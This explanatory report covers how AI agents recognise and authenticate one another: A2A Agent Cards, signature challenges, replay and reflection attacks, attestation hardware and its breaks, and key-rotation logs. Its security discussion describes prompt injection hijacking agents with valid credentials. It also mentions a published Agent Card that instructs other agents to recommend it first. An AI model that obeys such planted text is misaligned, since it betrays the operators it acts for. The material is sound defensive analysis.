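# How one AI agent recognises another: keys, lineage, credentials, past behaviour and challenges

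## What it means for one agent to recognise another

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue goals. It takes in information, keeps track of what has happened, plans, and acts through tools such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. Companies have begun to let their agents deal directly with other companies' agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller whose agent arranges a trip with the agents of a hotel and a train company. It lists agent spoofing, in which one agent poses as another, among the risks. Agent recognition is the task of working out which agent sent a message and whether it is the one it claims to be. The agent that states an identity is the *claimant*, and the agent that checks it is the *verifier*.

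Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent has bought parts from one supplier's sales agent for eight months. It then receives a message from a sender that claims to be the same sales agent, says its operator upgraded its model last week, and asks to go ahead with the next order. An upgrade would explain any change in tone or habits, but an impostor who has never read the earlier messages could also claim one to explain why the tone is wrong.

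### The parts of an agent

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into six components: a foundation model, a planning module, a memory system, a tool-execution layer, an interface to other agents, and the surrounding infrastructure that connects these to the world. Chu focuses on where attackers get in. A slightly different division is more useful for recognition, which depends on which parts can change and which parts someone else can copy.

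The *model* is a large file of numbers, called weights, fixed by training. Many unrelated agents can run on the same one. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes it results and runs its actions; it includes most of Chu's planning, tool and interface components. The *instructions* are the text that sets the model's role and limits, and an operator can rewrite them in a minute. The *memory* holds the current conversation and whatever the agent has stored from earlier ones. The *key* is a secret string the agent uses to make digital signatures or log in to services, and anyone who obtains it can do the same. The *instance* is one running copy of the whole. An operator may start a thousand instances and shut them down within hours.

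None of these parts identifies an agent the way a fingerprint identifies a person. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes this point in a review of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports, and sorts software identities into four levels. At the *model* level, identity belongs to the trained artifact, so two deployments of the same weights count as one thing even if they behave differently. At the *agent* level, it belongs to a particular configuration of instructions, persona, tools and credentials. At the *workload* level, it belongs to the process currently running on a certain machine. The *delegated* level concerns what a person or organisation has authorised the software to do on their behalf. The paper notes that this last level is not quite parallel to the others, since a model, an agent or a workload can each carry delegated authority.

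Whether the sales agent is the same one as last month's partner depends on the level. At the model level it is different, by its own account. At the agent level it is the same if the supplier kept its instructions, tools and credentials. At the workload level it has probably changed many times in eight months, as processes stopped and started, and nobody minded. At the delegated level it is the same as long as the supplier lets it sell on the supplier's behalf.

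The verifier therefore has to decide which level it cares about before it can answer "is this the same agent?" For a parts order, delegated authority matters most, because the supplier must deliver the goods and answer for the invoice. But over eight months the purchasing agent has also learned, for instance, how readily its partner corrects a mistake. The partner's habits came from a particular model and set of instructions, and they may not have survived the upgrade.

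### Four questions that come apart

Recognition is easy to confuse with related problems. To answer "Who is this?", the verifier must pick out one agent from all those it might be dealing with. "Is it really the one it claims to be?" is a narrower question, because the claimant has already given a name and the verifier only has to test it. Security engineers call this authentication. "What may it do?" is a question of authorisation, and answering "Should it be trusted?" means predicting how the agent will behave.

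A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The sales agent may be genuine but have no authority to change the supplier's bank details, or it may be genuine and authorised but quote a wrong price. Otsuka and colleagues argue that every current authentication mechanism checks the "container" of an identity, such as a certificate or a login token, but not its content, by which they mean the weights, the instructions and the intent behind the next action. They also describe the "confused deputy", an agent that has valid credentials but is led by an attacker's text to use its privileges against the wrong target.

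The purchasing agent could also reasonably deal with an agent it doesn't recognise if the order is small and payment follows delivery. It needs to recognise the other agent when it relies on something that belongs to one particular partner: a contract, a credit line, access to confidential drawings, or eight months of good conduct.

### Five possible senders

A message that appears to come from a past partner could come from that agent, a stranger, a thief who has the agent's key, a copy of the agent, or the same agent in an altered state. These senders differ in which parts of the original partner they have.

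| Sender | Key | Memory of the eight months | Model and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine agent | Genuine | Genuine | As its operator intends |
| Stranger | None, or its own | None, apart from what has leaked | Unknown |
| Thief with the key | Genuine | None, unless stolen as well | Unknown |
| Copy | Genuine, if copied along | Genuine up to the moment of copying | The same at first |
| Altered agent | Genuine | Genuine | Changed by new weights or injected instructions |

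A verifier that checks only the key can rule out only the stranger, who doesn't have it. The risk from the thief, who has stolen it, depends on how carefully operators protect their secrets, and the available figures are not reassuring. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are password-like strings that give access to a service. When agents share a key, a verifier cannot use it to tell them apart, and a leak from any one of them exposes them all.

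Copies are an awkward case because they are often made for innocent reasons. A supplier with many customers may well run fifty instances of its sales agent at once, all with the same key. Otsuka and colleagues describe a hostile use, in which someone runs hundreds of simultaneous instances under one agent identity to outvote others or inflate a reputation. At the moment of copying, nothing in the copy itself distinguishes it from the original. The two begin to differ only afterwards, as they have different conversations.

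An agent can also be altered innocently, as with the upgrade in the message, if it happened. The hostile form is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent hijacked in this way follows the attacker's instructions while its credentials stay valid. The signature on its token is still correct, and the fingerprint of the model file still matches.

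A verifier can mistake an impostor for the genuine agent, which is a *false acceptance*, or mistake the genuine agent for an impostor, which is a *false rejection*. In the example, a false acceptance may send money and confidential drawings to a fraudster, while a false rejection stops deliveries and may lose the manufacturer a good supplier. A stricter check usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and the right balance depends on what is at stake in the particular order. The two terms don't fit the altered agent well, because a verifier that accepts a hijacked sales agent has identified it correctly, at least at the agent level of key and memory, but is wrong to trust it.

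### How agents meet: the A2A protocol

Agents from different companies need a common format to find and address each other. One widely supported format is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for handing work from one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August, and more than 150 organisations support A2A.

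A2A treats the other agent as opaque. As Ghumare explains, the caller cannot see the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The caller receives only a card, a task number and the successive states of the task. This protects trade secrets and lets agents from different vendors work together, but it also prevents a verifier from inspecting most of the parts that could identify an agent.

The card, or Agent Card, is a short structured text file that an operator publishes at a standard location on its own web domain. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in the card. Eight are mandatory: the agent's name, description, version, network interfaces, capabilities, default input formats, default output formats and skills. The name of the organisation behind the agent, the login methods and any digital signatures are optional. The schema has no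 field for the underlying model, so an upgrade like the supplier's may change only the version number, or nothing in the card at all.

A client agent starts with the addresses of one or more candidates, fetches their cards, places the free text from the cards into its own model's input, and uses it to decide which agent to call. Sources for these addresses include catalogues of agents and direct configuration, both of which the A2A Project's *agent discovery* page describes. The protocol defined no standard interface for catalogues. In direct configuration, a developer writes the card's details or its address into the client, which is probably the most common arrangement between partners who already have a contract.

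Whoever controls the domain writes the card, and no third party has to confirm its contents. Yet Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, find that the card is the sole trust anchor for every later step, from login and the first message through task execution and any interruptions to completion. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) links the risk of spoofing in A2A to the lack of mandatory signing and of any central check. Signing would help, but Lotfi and colleagues observe that a signature only ties the card to the holder of a key and doesn't show whether the advertised skills are real.

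The purchasing agent faces a further difficulty because an Agent Card describes an agent that accepts tasks, whereas the unknown agent here is the one that made contact. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the body of an A2A message does not directly carry the sender's identity. Instead, the sender authenticates over the connection, one hop at a time, so if the sales agent's request comes through an intermediary, the purchasing agent learns only the intermediary's identity. One sensible precaution is to ignore the return address, fetch the card from the domain the supplier has always used, and reply there, much as a bank customer rings back on the number printed on their bank card. This exposes a stranger posing as the supplier, but not an attacker who has broken into the supplier's domain and replaced the card, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues treat as the more severe of the two scenarios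 they consider.

Public cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid ones. Two annotators read them all and agreed that 282 were benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, contained an instruction for other agents to recommend it first. No identity check would have caught this, because a publisher can include such an instruction without impersonating anyone.

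The same researchers then asked nine language models to judge the 310 cards. The task was to spot deceptive text, not impersonation, but the results show that missing fewer suspect cards can mean wrongly flagging many more benign ones. Phi-4 flagged all 28 cards that the annotators distrusted, but also 131 of the 282 benign ones, so an agent that used it to screen partners would turn away nearly half of the honest ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two benign cards but missed five of the 28.

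### What different kinds of study can establish

Research on recognition ranges from mathematical proofs to experiments on people, and a result of one kind often cannot stand in for another.

A formal analysis examines the rules of a protocol. Lotfi and colleagues turned the A2A specification into 929 statements, used them to build a model of 37 states and 76 transitions, and searched it for harmful sequences of steps that the rules permit. They assumed that every party obeys every rule, that all optional safeguards are on, and that nobody can break the cryptography. Language models did much of the work, and human experts then rejected four of the 16 candidate weaknesses as false and one as a duplicate. The remaining 11 should affect any faithful implementation of that version of A2A, but this type of analysis does not measure how often anyone exploits them. A security proof, by contrast,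 starts from stated assumptions and shows that certain attacks cannot succeed. If it assumes that the private key stays private, it does not cover attacks by someone who has stolen the key.

Design documents describe how a system should work, and some are at an early stage. Otsuka and colleagues note that a draft standard for agent authentication, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, contained only the words "TODO Security" in its section on security considerations.

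Field measurements record what people have deployed. The probe of 36.1 million domains did this for Agent Cards, but it could not reach agents whose addresses companies share privately, and the annotators judged the text of the cards without observing how the agents behaved. They labelled only one card malicious, which is too few to estimate how common attacks are.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues made ten doctored versions of each of 60 benign cards, one for each type of attack on their list. Each doctored card differed from its original only in the inserted attack, so the experiment could isolate the attack's effect. The best judge caught 97.0% of the 600 doctored cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 benign ones (1.7%), a sample so small that the true false alarm rate could easily be several times higher. On another set of 260 artificial cards, detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%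 depending on the judge. The researchers wrote or generated all these attacks themselves, and an opponent who studies the judge and adapts might evade detection more often.

Literature surveys are mainly useful for showing what nobody has tried. Chu reviewed 116 papers out of 1,634 records and found no benchmark for attacks that unfold across several sessions, which is how a patient impostor would proceed. Chu classified the papers alone, and the search largely left out hackers' conference talks and vendors' security advisories, where some of the practical work on attacks appears.

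## What a valid signature proves: protocols and their security proofs

A digital signature lets an agent show that it holds a secret without revealing it. The agent's software generates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. The software uses the private key to sign a text, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against that text. If even one character of the text changes, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one on today's computers.

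### The check, step by step

Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, sets out a check of this kind in detail. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months. For the manufacturer and its supplier, the check would run like this:

1. The supplier registers its sales agent's public key with an identity provider, a server that keeps a register of agents. The private key stays with the agent, in encrypted storage.
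2. A message arrives in the sales agent's name. The purchasing agent asks the identity provider for a challenge, which consists of 32 random bytes and an expiry time five minutes away.
3. The purchasing agent sends the challenge to the sender and asks for a signature on it.
4. The sender signs the challenge and returns the signature together with a public key.
5. The purchasing agent checks that the signature fits the challenge and the public key, that this public key is the one on the register, that the five minutes have not run out, and that nobody has used the challenge before.

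Checking the signature alone would stop almost nobody, because a stranger can quickly generate a new key pair and sign with it. Comparing the stranger's public key with the one in the register stops this, because the two keys differ. *AID-1* (Watts, 2026), another Internet-Draft, makes it a general rule that a verifier must not trust a public key merely because it came with the message.

The random challenge stops *replay*, in which an attacker records a genuine reply and sends it again. Suppose the purchasing agent always asked for a signature on the words "I am the sales agent". An eavesdropper could record the reply on Monday and use it to pass the check on Tuesday. Using the date as the challenge would not be enough, since an attacker could trick the sales agent into signing Thursday's date on Wednesday. Engineers therefore use a *nonce*, a number used only once, and choose it at random.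 With 32 random bytes, the probability that any two challenges match is below 1 in 10^53 even after a trillion checks. The expiry time limits how long an attacker who intercepts a fresh reply can wait before using it.

*Reflection* is a less obvious attack, in which the target answers its own challenge. It works when two parties use the same key and the same procedure to check each other. Suppose the supplier runs fifty instances of its sales agent with one key, and they check each other before they share customer files:

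1. The attacker contacts instance A and claims to be instance B.
2. A sends the attacker a challenge.
3. The attacker opens a second connection to A, pretends to be an instance that wants to check A, and sends the same challenge back.
4. A signs it.
5. The attacker returns A's signature on the original connection. A tests it with the shared public key and accepts it.

The attacker never had the key. The trick fails between the manufacturer and the supplier because the purchasing agent's signature matches its own public key, not the sales agent's. Instances that share a key need other protection, such as including the signer's name in the signed text so that A would recognise its own reply. Fane's description of the challenge doesn't require it to include either party's name.

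Even a sound check covers only part of a conversation, because an attacker who controls the connection could let the genuine agent answer the challenge and then insert a false order. *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents* (Duda, Korczynski and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by having the two agents agree on a temporary secret that protects the rest of the exchange. In Watts's design, the agent signs an "envelope" for each action, containing a nonce, a period of validity, the intended recipient and a digest of the message. A digest is a short string that a hash function calculates from a text, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same digest. Naming the recipient prevents a signature meant for one verifier from working with another, and makes it harder for an impostor to pass a live challenge on to the real agent.

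### Names made from keys

The register must list each public key under a name. One option is a *decentralised identifier* (DID), a format from the World Wide Web Consortium. A DID points to a small document that lists an agent's public keys and the addresses of related services. Fane's example is `did:opena2a:agent:aim_7f3a9c2e`, whose document also names the organisation that controls the agent. No central office has to issue DIDs, but somebody still has to store each document and supply the right version.

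A *self-certifying name* removes some of that dependence, because the agent's software calculates it from the public key. Duda and colleagues apply two hash functions to the key in turn and write the 160-bit result as 32 letters and digits. Anyone who has both the name and the key can redo the calculation, so a dishonest register cannot substitute a different key under the same name. But a verifier that has only the name cannot calculate the key from it and must look the key up somewhere. The 32 characters also look random, so nobody can tell from them that the name belongs to the supplier.

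For that reason Duda and colleagues combine the hashed names with ordinary domain names, which people recognise, and suggest storing the keys in signed records in the domain name system. A verifier that relies on these records trusts whoever controls the domain, as it does with an Agent Card.

Fane's names also come from a hash of the public key, but they keep only its first eight hexadecimal characters. Each character carries four bits, so there are N = 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible names. If n agents register, the probability that at least two share a name is roughly

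P ≈ 1 − e^(−n²/2N).

This gives a 1.2% chance of a clash for 10,000 agents, 50% for about 77,000 and 99% for 200,000. These agent counts are small compared with 4.3 billion because any two agents can clash, and 77,000 agents form about three billion pairs.

Deliberately matching one chosen agent's name takes more work. The attacker generates key pairs until one produces that name, which takes 4.3 billion tries on average, or about 12 hours at an assumed 100,000 tries per second. Matching any one of 10,000 registered names takes only about 430,000 tries, or four seconds. With Duda and colleagues' 160 bits, matching a chosen name would take about 10^48 tries.

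Fane's verifier limits the damage by comparing the whole public key with the registered one, not just the short name. An impostor with the name `aim_7f3a9c2e` but a different key fails the check. Software that uses the short name alone is still at risk. Fane's sample audit log and sample policy file both identify agents this way, so if two agents shared a short name, the log could record one agent's misconduct under the other's name, or the policy could give one agent the other's permissions. A longer name would avoid the problem with almost no overhead.

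### What a security proof delivers

Both Fane and Watts use a signature scheme called Ed25519, for which cryptographers have published security proofs. These proofs consider an attacker who knows the public key and can request signatures on as many texts as it likes. The attacker succeeds if it then produces a valid signature on a text it never asked about. The proofs show that any method with a realistic chance of success could also be used to recover a secret number from a point on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have looked for decades without finding a fast way to do this on ordinary computers.

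A large quantum computer could solve that problem, so Fane recommends adding a second signature of a newer type. The second signature is 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for the Ed25519 signature.

The proof for the whole check builds on the result for the signature scheme. If the purchasing agent accepts, then somebody forged a signature, a challenge repeated, or somebody with access to the private key signed this particular challenge after the identity provider issued it. Forgery is infeasible and repetition is negligibly likely, which leaves the third possibility. The argument assumes that the private key is secret, the register is honest, the random numbers really are random and the software has no relevant bugs.

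Even when all of this holds, the signature proves only that something able to use the registered private key signed these 32 bytes within the last five minutes. Several of the senders that the purchasing agent needs to guard against would meet that condition.

One of them is the thief with the key. Fane requires operators to encrypt stored keys and recommends that software also support special hardware for them. This makes theft harder, but if a key is stolen anyway, the check does not reveal the theft until the supplier notices and has the key revoked.

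Shared keys cause trouble even when no one steals them. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, describes coding agents that run on engineers' laptops and act in the company's cloud account on the engineers' behalf. The company wants its logs to show whether the engineer or the agent did something. Steele's solution uses the session or thread number that Claude Code, Codex and Amp each attach to the tools they start, which the login system can copy into a signed token. Steele notes that this part is easy because agents are generally not malicious and don't hide. A malicious program on the same laptop could omit the number or invent one, and the token's signature would still be valid.

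An attacker may also persuade the agent to sign. The game in the proof allows the attacker to ask for signatures, so if a planted instruction leads the sales agent to sign, the signature does not count as a forgery. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a related case, the "signing oracle", in which someone with ordinary access to a model obtains signed outputs for any input they choose.

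If the sales agent used one key both to answer challenges and to sign the digests of contracts, an attacker could send it the digest of a false contract as a "random" challenge and receive a valid signature on the contract. The digest would be the right length, because the hash function SHA-256 produces 32-byte digests and Fane's challenges are also 32 bytes. Designers prevent this attack by using separate keys or by adding a label to the signed text that states its purpose.

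Finally, the model can change while the key stays the same. The key belongs to the harness, so an operator who replaces the model has no technical reason to change the key. Fane's identity file has an agent-type field, with values such as "claude" or "gpt", but the agent's owner fills it in and Fane forbids using it in security decisions. A valid signature on last week's message from the supplier would not show whether the upgrade took place.

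### Tying a key to software

Hardware attestation is meant to connect the key to the software that uses it. It relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a processor that isolates programs from the machine's other software. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), with a TEE a cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data.

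The manufacturer builds a signing key into each processor. *πCreds* (2026) describes how, when a program starts in the TEE, the processor calculates a *measurement* (essentially a digest of the loaded code) and signs a report that contains it. The program can generate the agent's key pair inside the TEE and have the processor include a digest of the public key in the same report. A verifier can then check the manufacturer's certificate, compare the measurement with that of the software it expects, and conclude that this software holds the private key.

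The verifier has to know which measurement to expect, so the supplier or someone else must publish it. The report describes the software as it was at startup, so a later prompt injection doesn't change the measurement.

Cloud companies offer a related service in which the platform, rather than the chip, identifies the program. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has introduced a preview of a service that gives each *workload*, or running program, its own identity. AWS bases the identity on information from the service that runs the workload. The workload can then present outside services with a signed token or certificate in the format of SPIFFE, an open specification for identifying software. One purpose is to distinguish agents that share an account role, which addresses part of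 the problem of shared credentials.

Operators that use AWS's hosting service for agents get a workload identity automatically, and those that host agents elsewhere can create one manually, according to AWS's *Understanding agent identities*. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS also announced a product at its December 2026 conference that will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity.

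These identities are most useful within one company's cloud. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), the Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout points out that large firms run agents on several clouds and platforms, and doubts that the industry has fully solved how to govern them together. She also advises customers to seek independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent software and the security controls. Similarly, if AWS vouches for the sales agent, the purchasing agent relies on AWS to have identified the workload correctly. It still has to learn from the supplier which workload is the sales agent.

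### Signed weights and signed answers

Sharif proposes to extend signatures to the model itself. The developer signs a digest of the training data and then a digest of the weights. Anyone who compresses the model signs a record that links the compressed version to the original. When an operator deploys the model, a *deployment attestation* ties a new signing key to the digest of the weights and to a report from the hardware. The system uses that key to sign each answer, together with the time, a nonce, and the digests of the question and the weights. Each record contains a digest of the one before it, so an auditor can follow the chain from a single answer back to the training data.

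With such a system, the purchasing agent could check whether the supplier's model had changed by comparing the weight digest in the latest message with last month's. It could also detect a *silent substitution*, in which a provider switches to a cheaper model without telling its customers. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed individual answers in this way. The draft's six-month term ended on 2 October.

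The digest shows that the weights differ but not by how much, because a tiny correction changes it as completely as a new model does. It also doesn't cover the agent's instructions, memory or tools.

A dishonest provider poses a harder problem because it controls the signing key and could run the cheap model while still signing the old digest. The signature would then prove only that the provider made the claim. The hardware report in the deployment attestation should prevent this substitution, so the scheme is only as reliable as the hardware.

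### Attacks on attestation hardware

Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (2026) how to extract the keys that sign these hardware reports. The attack, which they disclosed in October 2025, uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker observe the data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

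Recent server processors encrypt data on the memory bus deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who cannot read a value can therefore still recognise it when it appears at that address again.

Chuang and colleagues used this against Intel's signing software. To make a signature, the software works through a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick an entry from a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry as the software filled the table, then worked out the secret number from which entries it read back. One signature was enough to obtain the attestation key.

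The machine they attacked was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. They could use its key to sign reports for software that ran without any protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran a language model application outside the TEE while it appeared to run inside. Sharif's sample deployment record relies on an Nvidia processor in the same confidential mode, so a provider with this equipment could run one model and attest to another.

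The attack requires physical access to the machine, and the manufacturers do not promise protection against that. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope, as Intel had done for Wiretap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on an older type of memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption on current chips with a software update. An older Intel design for personal computers did vary its encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

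Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when a customer rents a machine in a guarded data centre from a company it trusts, but less so for agent recognition, where the machine may belong to the claimant. If the supplier runs the sales agent on a server in its own building, its staff can install an interposer, and the manufacturer's certificate does not rule this out. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have since begun to check that a processor is in a secure location, or to accept only particular processors they know to be in one.

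Location checks do not help against every attack. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan server processors using software alone. AMD derives each attestation key by hashing this secret repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware. Someone who steals a key can hash it further to get older ones, but cannot reverse the hash to get newer ones. AMD can therefore recover from a leaked key by issuing a firmware update, as long as the root secret stays hidden.

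Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on the security processor. AMD had mentioned the flaw in a 2021 bulletin without giving technical details. Shen and Qin then recovered the root secret by exploiting a weakness in the fuses that hold it, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing. With the secret, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including updates that AMD has not yet released.

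The attacker needs full control of the host machine, including the ability to replace its firmware. A cloud company has this control, and an intruder who breaks into its administration system might too. TEEs exist to protect customers from both. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first processor generation with this form of attestation. A verifier could refuse all reports from Milan processors, but it would also turn away honest agents that run on them.

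### Do keys settle identity?

Watts uses the term "trust-domain collapse" for the mistake of treating one valid signal as proof of everything else. The AID-1 draft lists six pairs of things a verifier must distinguish. The examples here apply those pairs to the sales agent.

| What the verifier has established | What does not follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | The signer's identity | A stranger signs with a key pair it has just made |
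| The signer's identity | A right to act for someone else | The genuine sales agent claims to speak for a sister company |
| A right to act for someone else | Permission for this action | It may take orders for the supplier, but not grant a customer more time to pay |
| Permission for this action | Where and how the action ran | It may confirm orders, but sent this confirmation from an unapproved machine |
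| Where and how the action ran | The truth of the result | Approved software on a genuine chip issues an invoice for the wrong quantity |
| The file is unaltered | Its content is correct | A drawing arrives intact, but with its dimensions in the wrong units |

Duda and colleagues close the gap between signature and identity by defining an identity as an identifier together with a public key, so whoever can sign with the key has the identity. This works well where only the key matters, as with a digital account that anyone with the key can control. It has odd consequences for the purchasing agent, because a thief with the sales agent's key would *be* the sales agent, and the sales agent would become a different agent when it replaced its key. Duda and colleagues treat trust separately and base it on the provider behind the agent, who can answer for what the agent does.

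The disagreement is therefore partly about wording, but the wording affects what a verifier checks. In Watts's procedure, checking the signature is the sixth of 16 steps. Before that, the verifier looks up the key in an independent source and confirms whose it is. Afterwards, it checks the recipient, the delegation, the permission, the time limits and whether anyone has revoked the authority, among other things. In Fane's design, the results of signature checks are likewise only part of a broader trust score.

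Watts reports no experiments, but none are needed for the list, because a single counterexample is enough to show that one thing does not imply another. Counterexamples don't show how often the gaps lead to real losses, which matters because the extra steps can delay legitimate actions. If a required revocation register is unreachable, Watts allows the verifier to answer "deny" or "indeterminate" but never "allow". A purchasing agent that followed this rule would hold up even genuine orders during an outage.

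## Whether it is still the same agent: designs for upgrades, copies and successors

When an agent's name comes from its public key, replacing the key changes the name. But operators should replace keys from time to time, and must replace any that are stolen. The supplier may also want to move its sales agent to another server, give it a new model or run more copies of it. To follow these changes, the purchasing agent needs a record of the sales agent's *lineage*, the chain of versions, copies and successors that connects today's agent with the one it first dealt with.

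### Replacing a key

The obvious method is to sign the new key with the old one. The supplier signs the statement "the sales agent's new key is K1" with its old key pair, K0. Anyone who knows the public half of K0 can check the statement and switch to K1. After several replacements, a chain of such statements links the first key to the current one.

The method fails if K0 is stolen. The thief can sign a statement that appoints their own key, and partners who accept it will then reject the genuine agent. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (Smith, 2019) therefore requires a different key to authorise the replacement. An operator could reserve a special key for this, but each use exposes that key a little, so eventually it also needs a replacement, which a third key has to authorise.

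Smith avoids this regress with *pre-rotation*, in which the operator commits to the next key before it needs it. When the supplier creates K0, it also creates K1, publishes only a digest of K1's public half and locks the private half away. To replace K0, it reveals the public half of K1, signs the replacement with K1 and adds a digest of K2. A short log for the sales agent might look like this:

| Event | Content | Signing key |
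|---|---|---|
| 0: creation, February | Public key K0; digest of public key K1 | K0 |
| 1: key replacement, June | Digest of event 0; public key K1; digest of public key K2 | K1 |
| 2: notice, September | Digest of event 1; digest of a notice that the supplier has upgraded the model | K1 |

The purchasing agent calculates the digest of K1 and compares it with the one in event 0. It also checks the signatures and recalculates the digests that link the events. The agent's permanent name comes from event 0, so it stays the same even though K0 is no longer used.

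Suppose a thief copies K1 in October. The thief can sign false orders and false notices that look like event 2, but can't take over the name with K1 alone. That would require adding another key replacement, which must reveal a public key that matches the digest of K2 and carry a signature made with K2. Once the supplier notices the theft, it publishes a replacement that brings K2 into use, and partners stop accepting K1. Under Smith's rules, this replacement can also override notices that the thief has added to the log in the meantime.

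The protection depends on where the supplier keeps K2. If K2 is on the same disk as K1, the thief will probably take both. Smith concedes that someone who obtains the next key before its first use can take over the name permanently, and that the supplier's own attempt to replace the key would look like the forgery. No administrator can restore the name, because KERI is meant to work without one. A company that ran a register could enter a new key for the supplier, but partners would then have to trust the company.

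A thief with K1 cannot authorise the next key replacement, but can still sign a false version of event 1 that contains the digest of the thief's own key instead of K2's. This version passes every check. A partner that already has the original event 1 will notice the conflict, but a new customer that sees only the false one will not.

### Logs that expose two histories

Because each event contains a digest of the one before, nobody can change an old event without changing all the later ones. Someone who has the keys can still write two complete histories and show them to different people. But two validly signed events with the same number and different contents prove that this has happened, and a single copy of the original is enough to detect it. In KERI, servers called witnesses store events and sign receipts for them, so the purchasing agent can compare the supplier's log with copies from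 several witnesses.

The web has used a similar idea for years. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm which public key belongs to which domain, and an attacker may trick an authority into certifying the wrong key. In Certificate Transparency, servers keep public, append-only logs of the certificates that authorities issue, so a domain's owner can search for certificates they never requested. Smith notes that attackers who hijack domain names still obtain false certificates, since the logs can reveal these certificates but don't stop authorities from issuing them.

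A *Merkle tree* makes it efficient to compare copies of a large log. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, until one digest, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, a server supplies about log₂ n digests. For a million entries that is 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. Two customers with different roots for a log of the same length know that they have seen different histories. But if the log's operator always shows the manufacturer one tree and everyone else another, nobody will notice until the manufacturer compares its root with someone else's.

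If the supplier and a thief have each signed their own version of event 1, both signatures are valid, so finding the conflict doesn't show which version is the supplier's. The purchasing agent can keep to the version it saw first, or someone at the manufacturer can phone the supplier.

### Which copy is the partner?

Suppose an engineer at the supplier copies the sales agent's whole directory to a second server and starts both copies. Both have K1 and the memory of the last eight months, so both pass every check of the key and the log and can answer questions about past orders. A permanent name doesn't help either. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) points out that anyone who copies the directory copies the name with it. Since none of these checks can tell the copies apart, the purchasing agent needs a rule for forks.

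The supplier could give every instance its own key and sign each one with a master key. The purchasing agent could then tell which of the fifty instances it was talking to, and the supplier could cancel a stolen key without affecting the others. But some instances run for only a few hours, so the supplier would be issuing and cancelling keys all day. Anyone who stole the master key could create any number of instances that pass as valid. And if an engineer copies an instance together with its key, the purchasing agent again can't tell the two apart.

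Registering each copy as a *child identity*, with its own name and log, makes the fork visible. In Smith's design, the parent's log contains a digest of the event that creates the child, and that event points back to the digest's place in the log. A thief who has only the child's keys cannot take over the child permanently, because replacing the keys also requires an entry by the parent. However, the purchasing agent can't simply continue the old relationship and has to decide how far the parent's eight good months count for the child. A dishonest supplier could also start a fresh child after every scandal.

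First-come continuity allows only one copy of an agent to carry on. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a control program, the Continuity Kernel, that must approve every change to an agent's stored state. Each proposed change names the exact state it builds on. If two copies propose changes to the same state, the kernel accepts at most one, and the other fails because its starting point is out of date. To move an agent, the kernel first withdraws the old server's right to make changes and then activates the new one. He and Yu tested the rules on a computer model of limited size and found no violation in any of its 2.8 million reachable states. The result assumes, among other things, that every change passes through the kernel and that its signing keys are safe.

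This rule prevents the supplier from running fifty equal copies of one agent, and it favours whichever copy is fastest. If the accidental copy on the second server records the next order first, it becomes the sales agent and the original is locked out. A thief who acts quickly could lock out the original in the same way. If the kernel is unavailable, no copy can continue.

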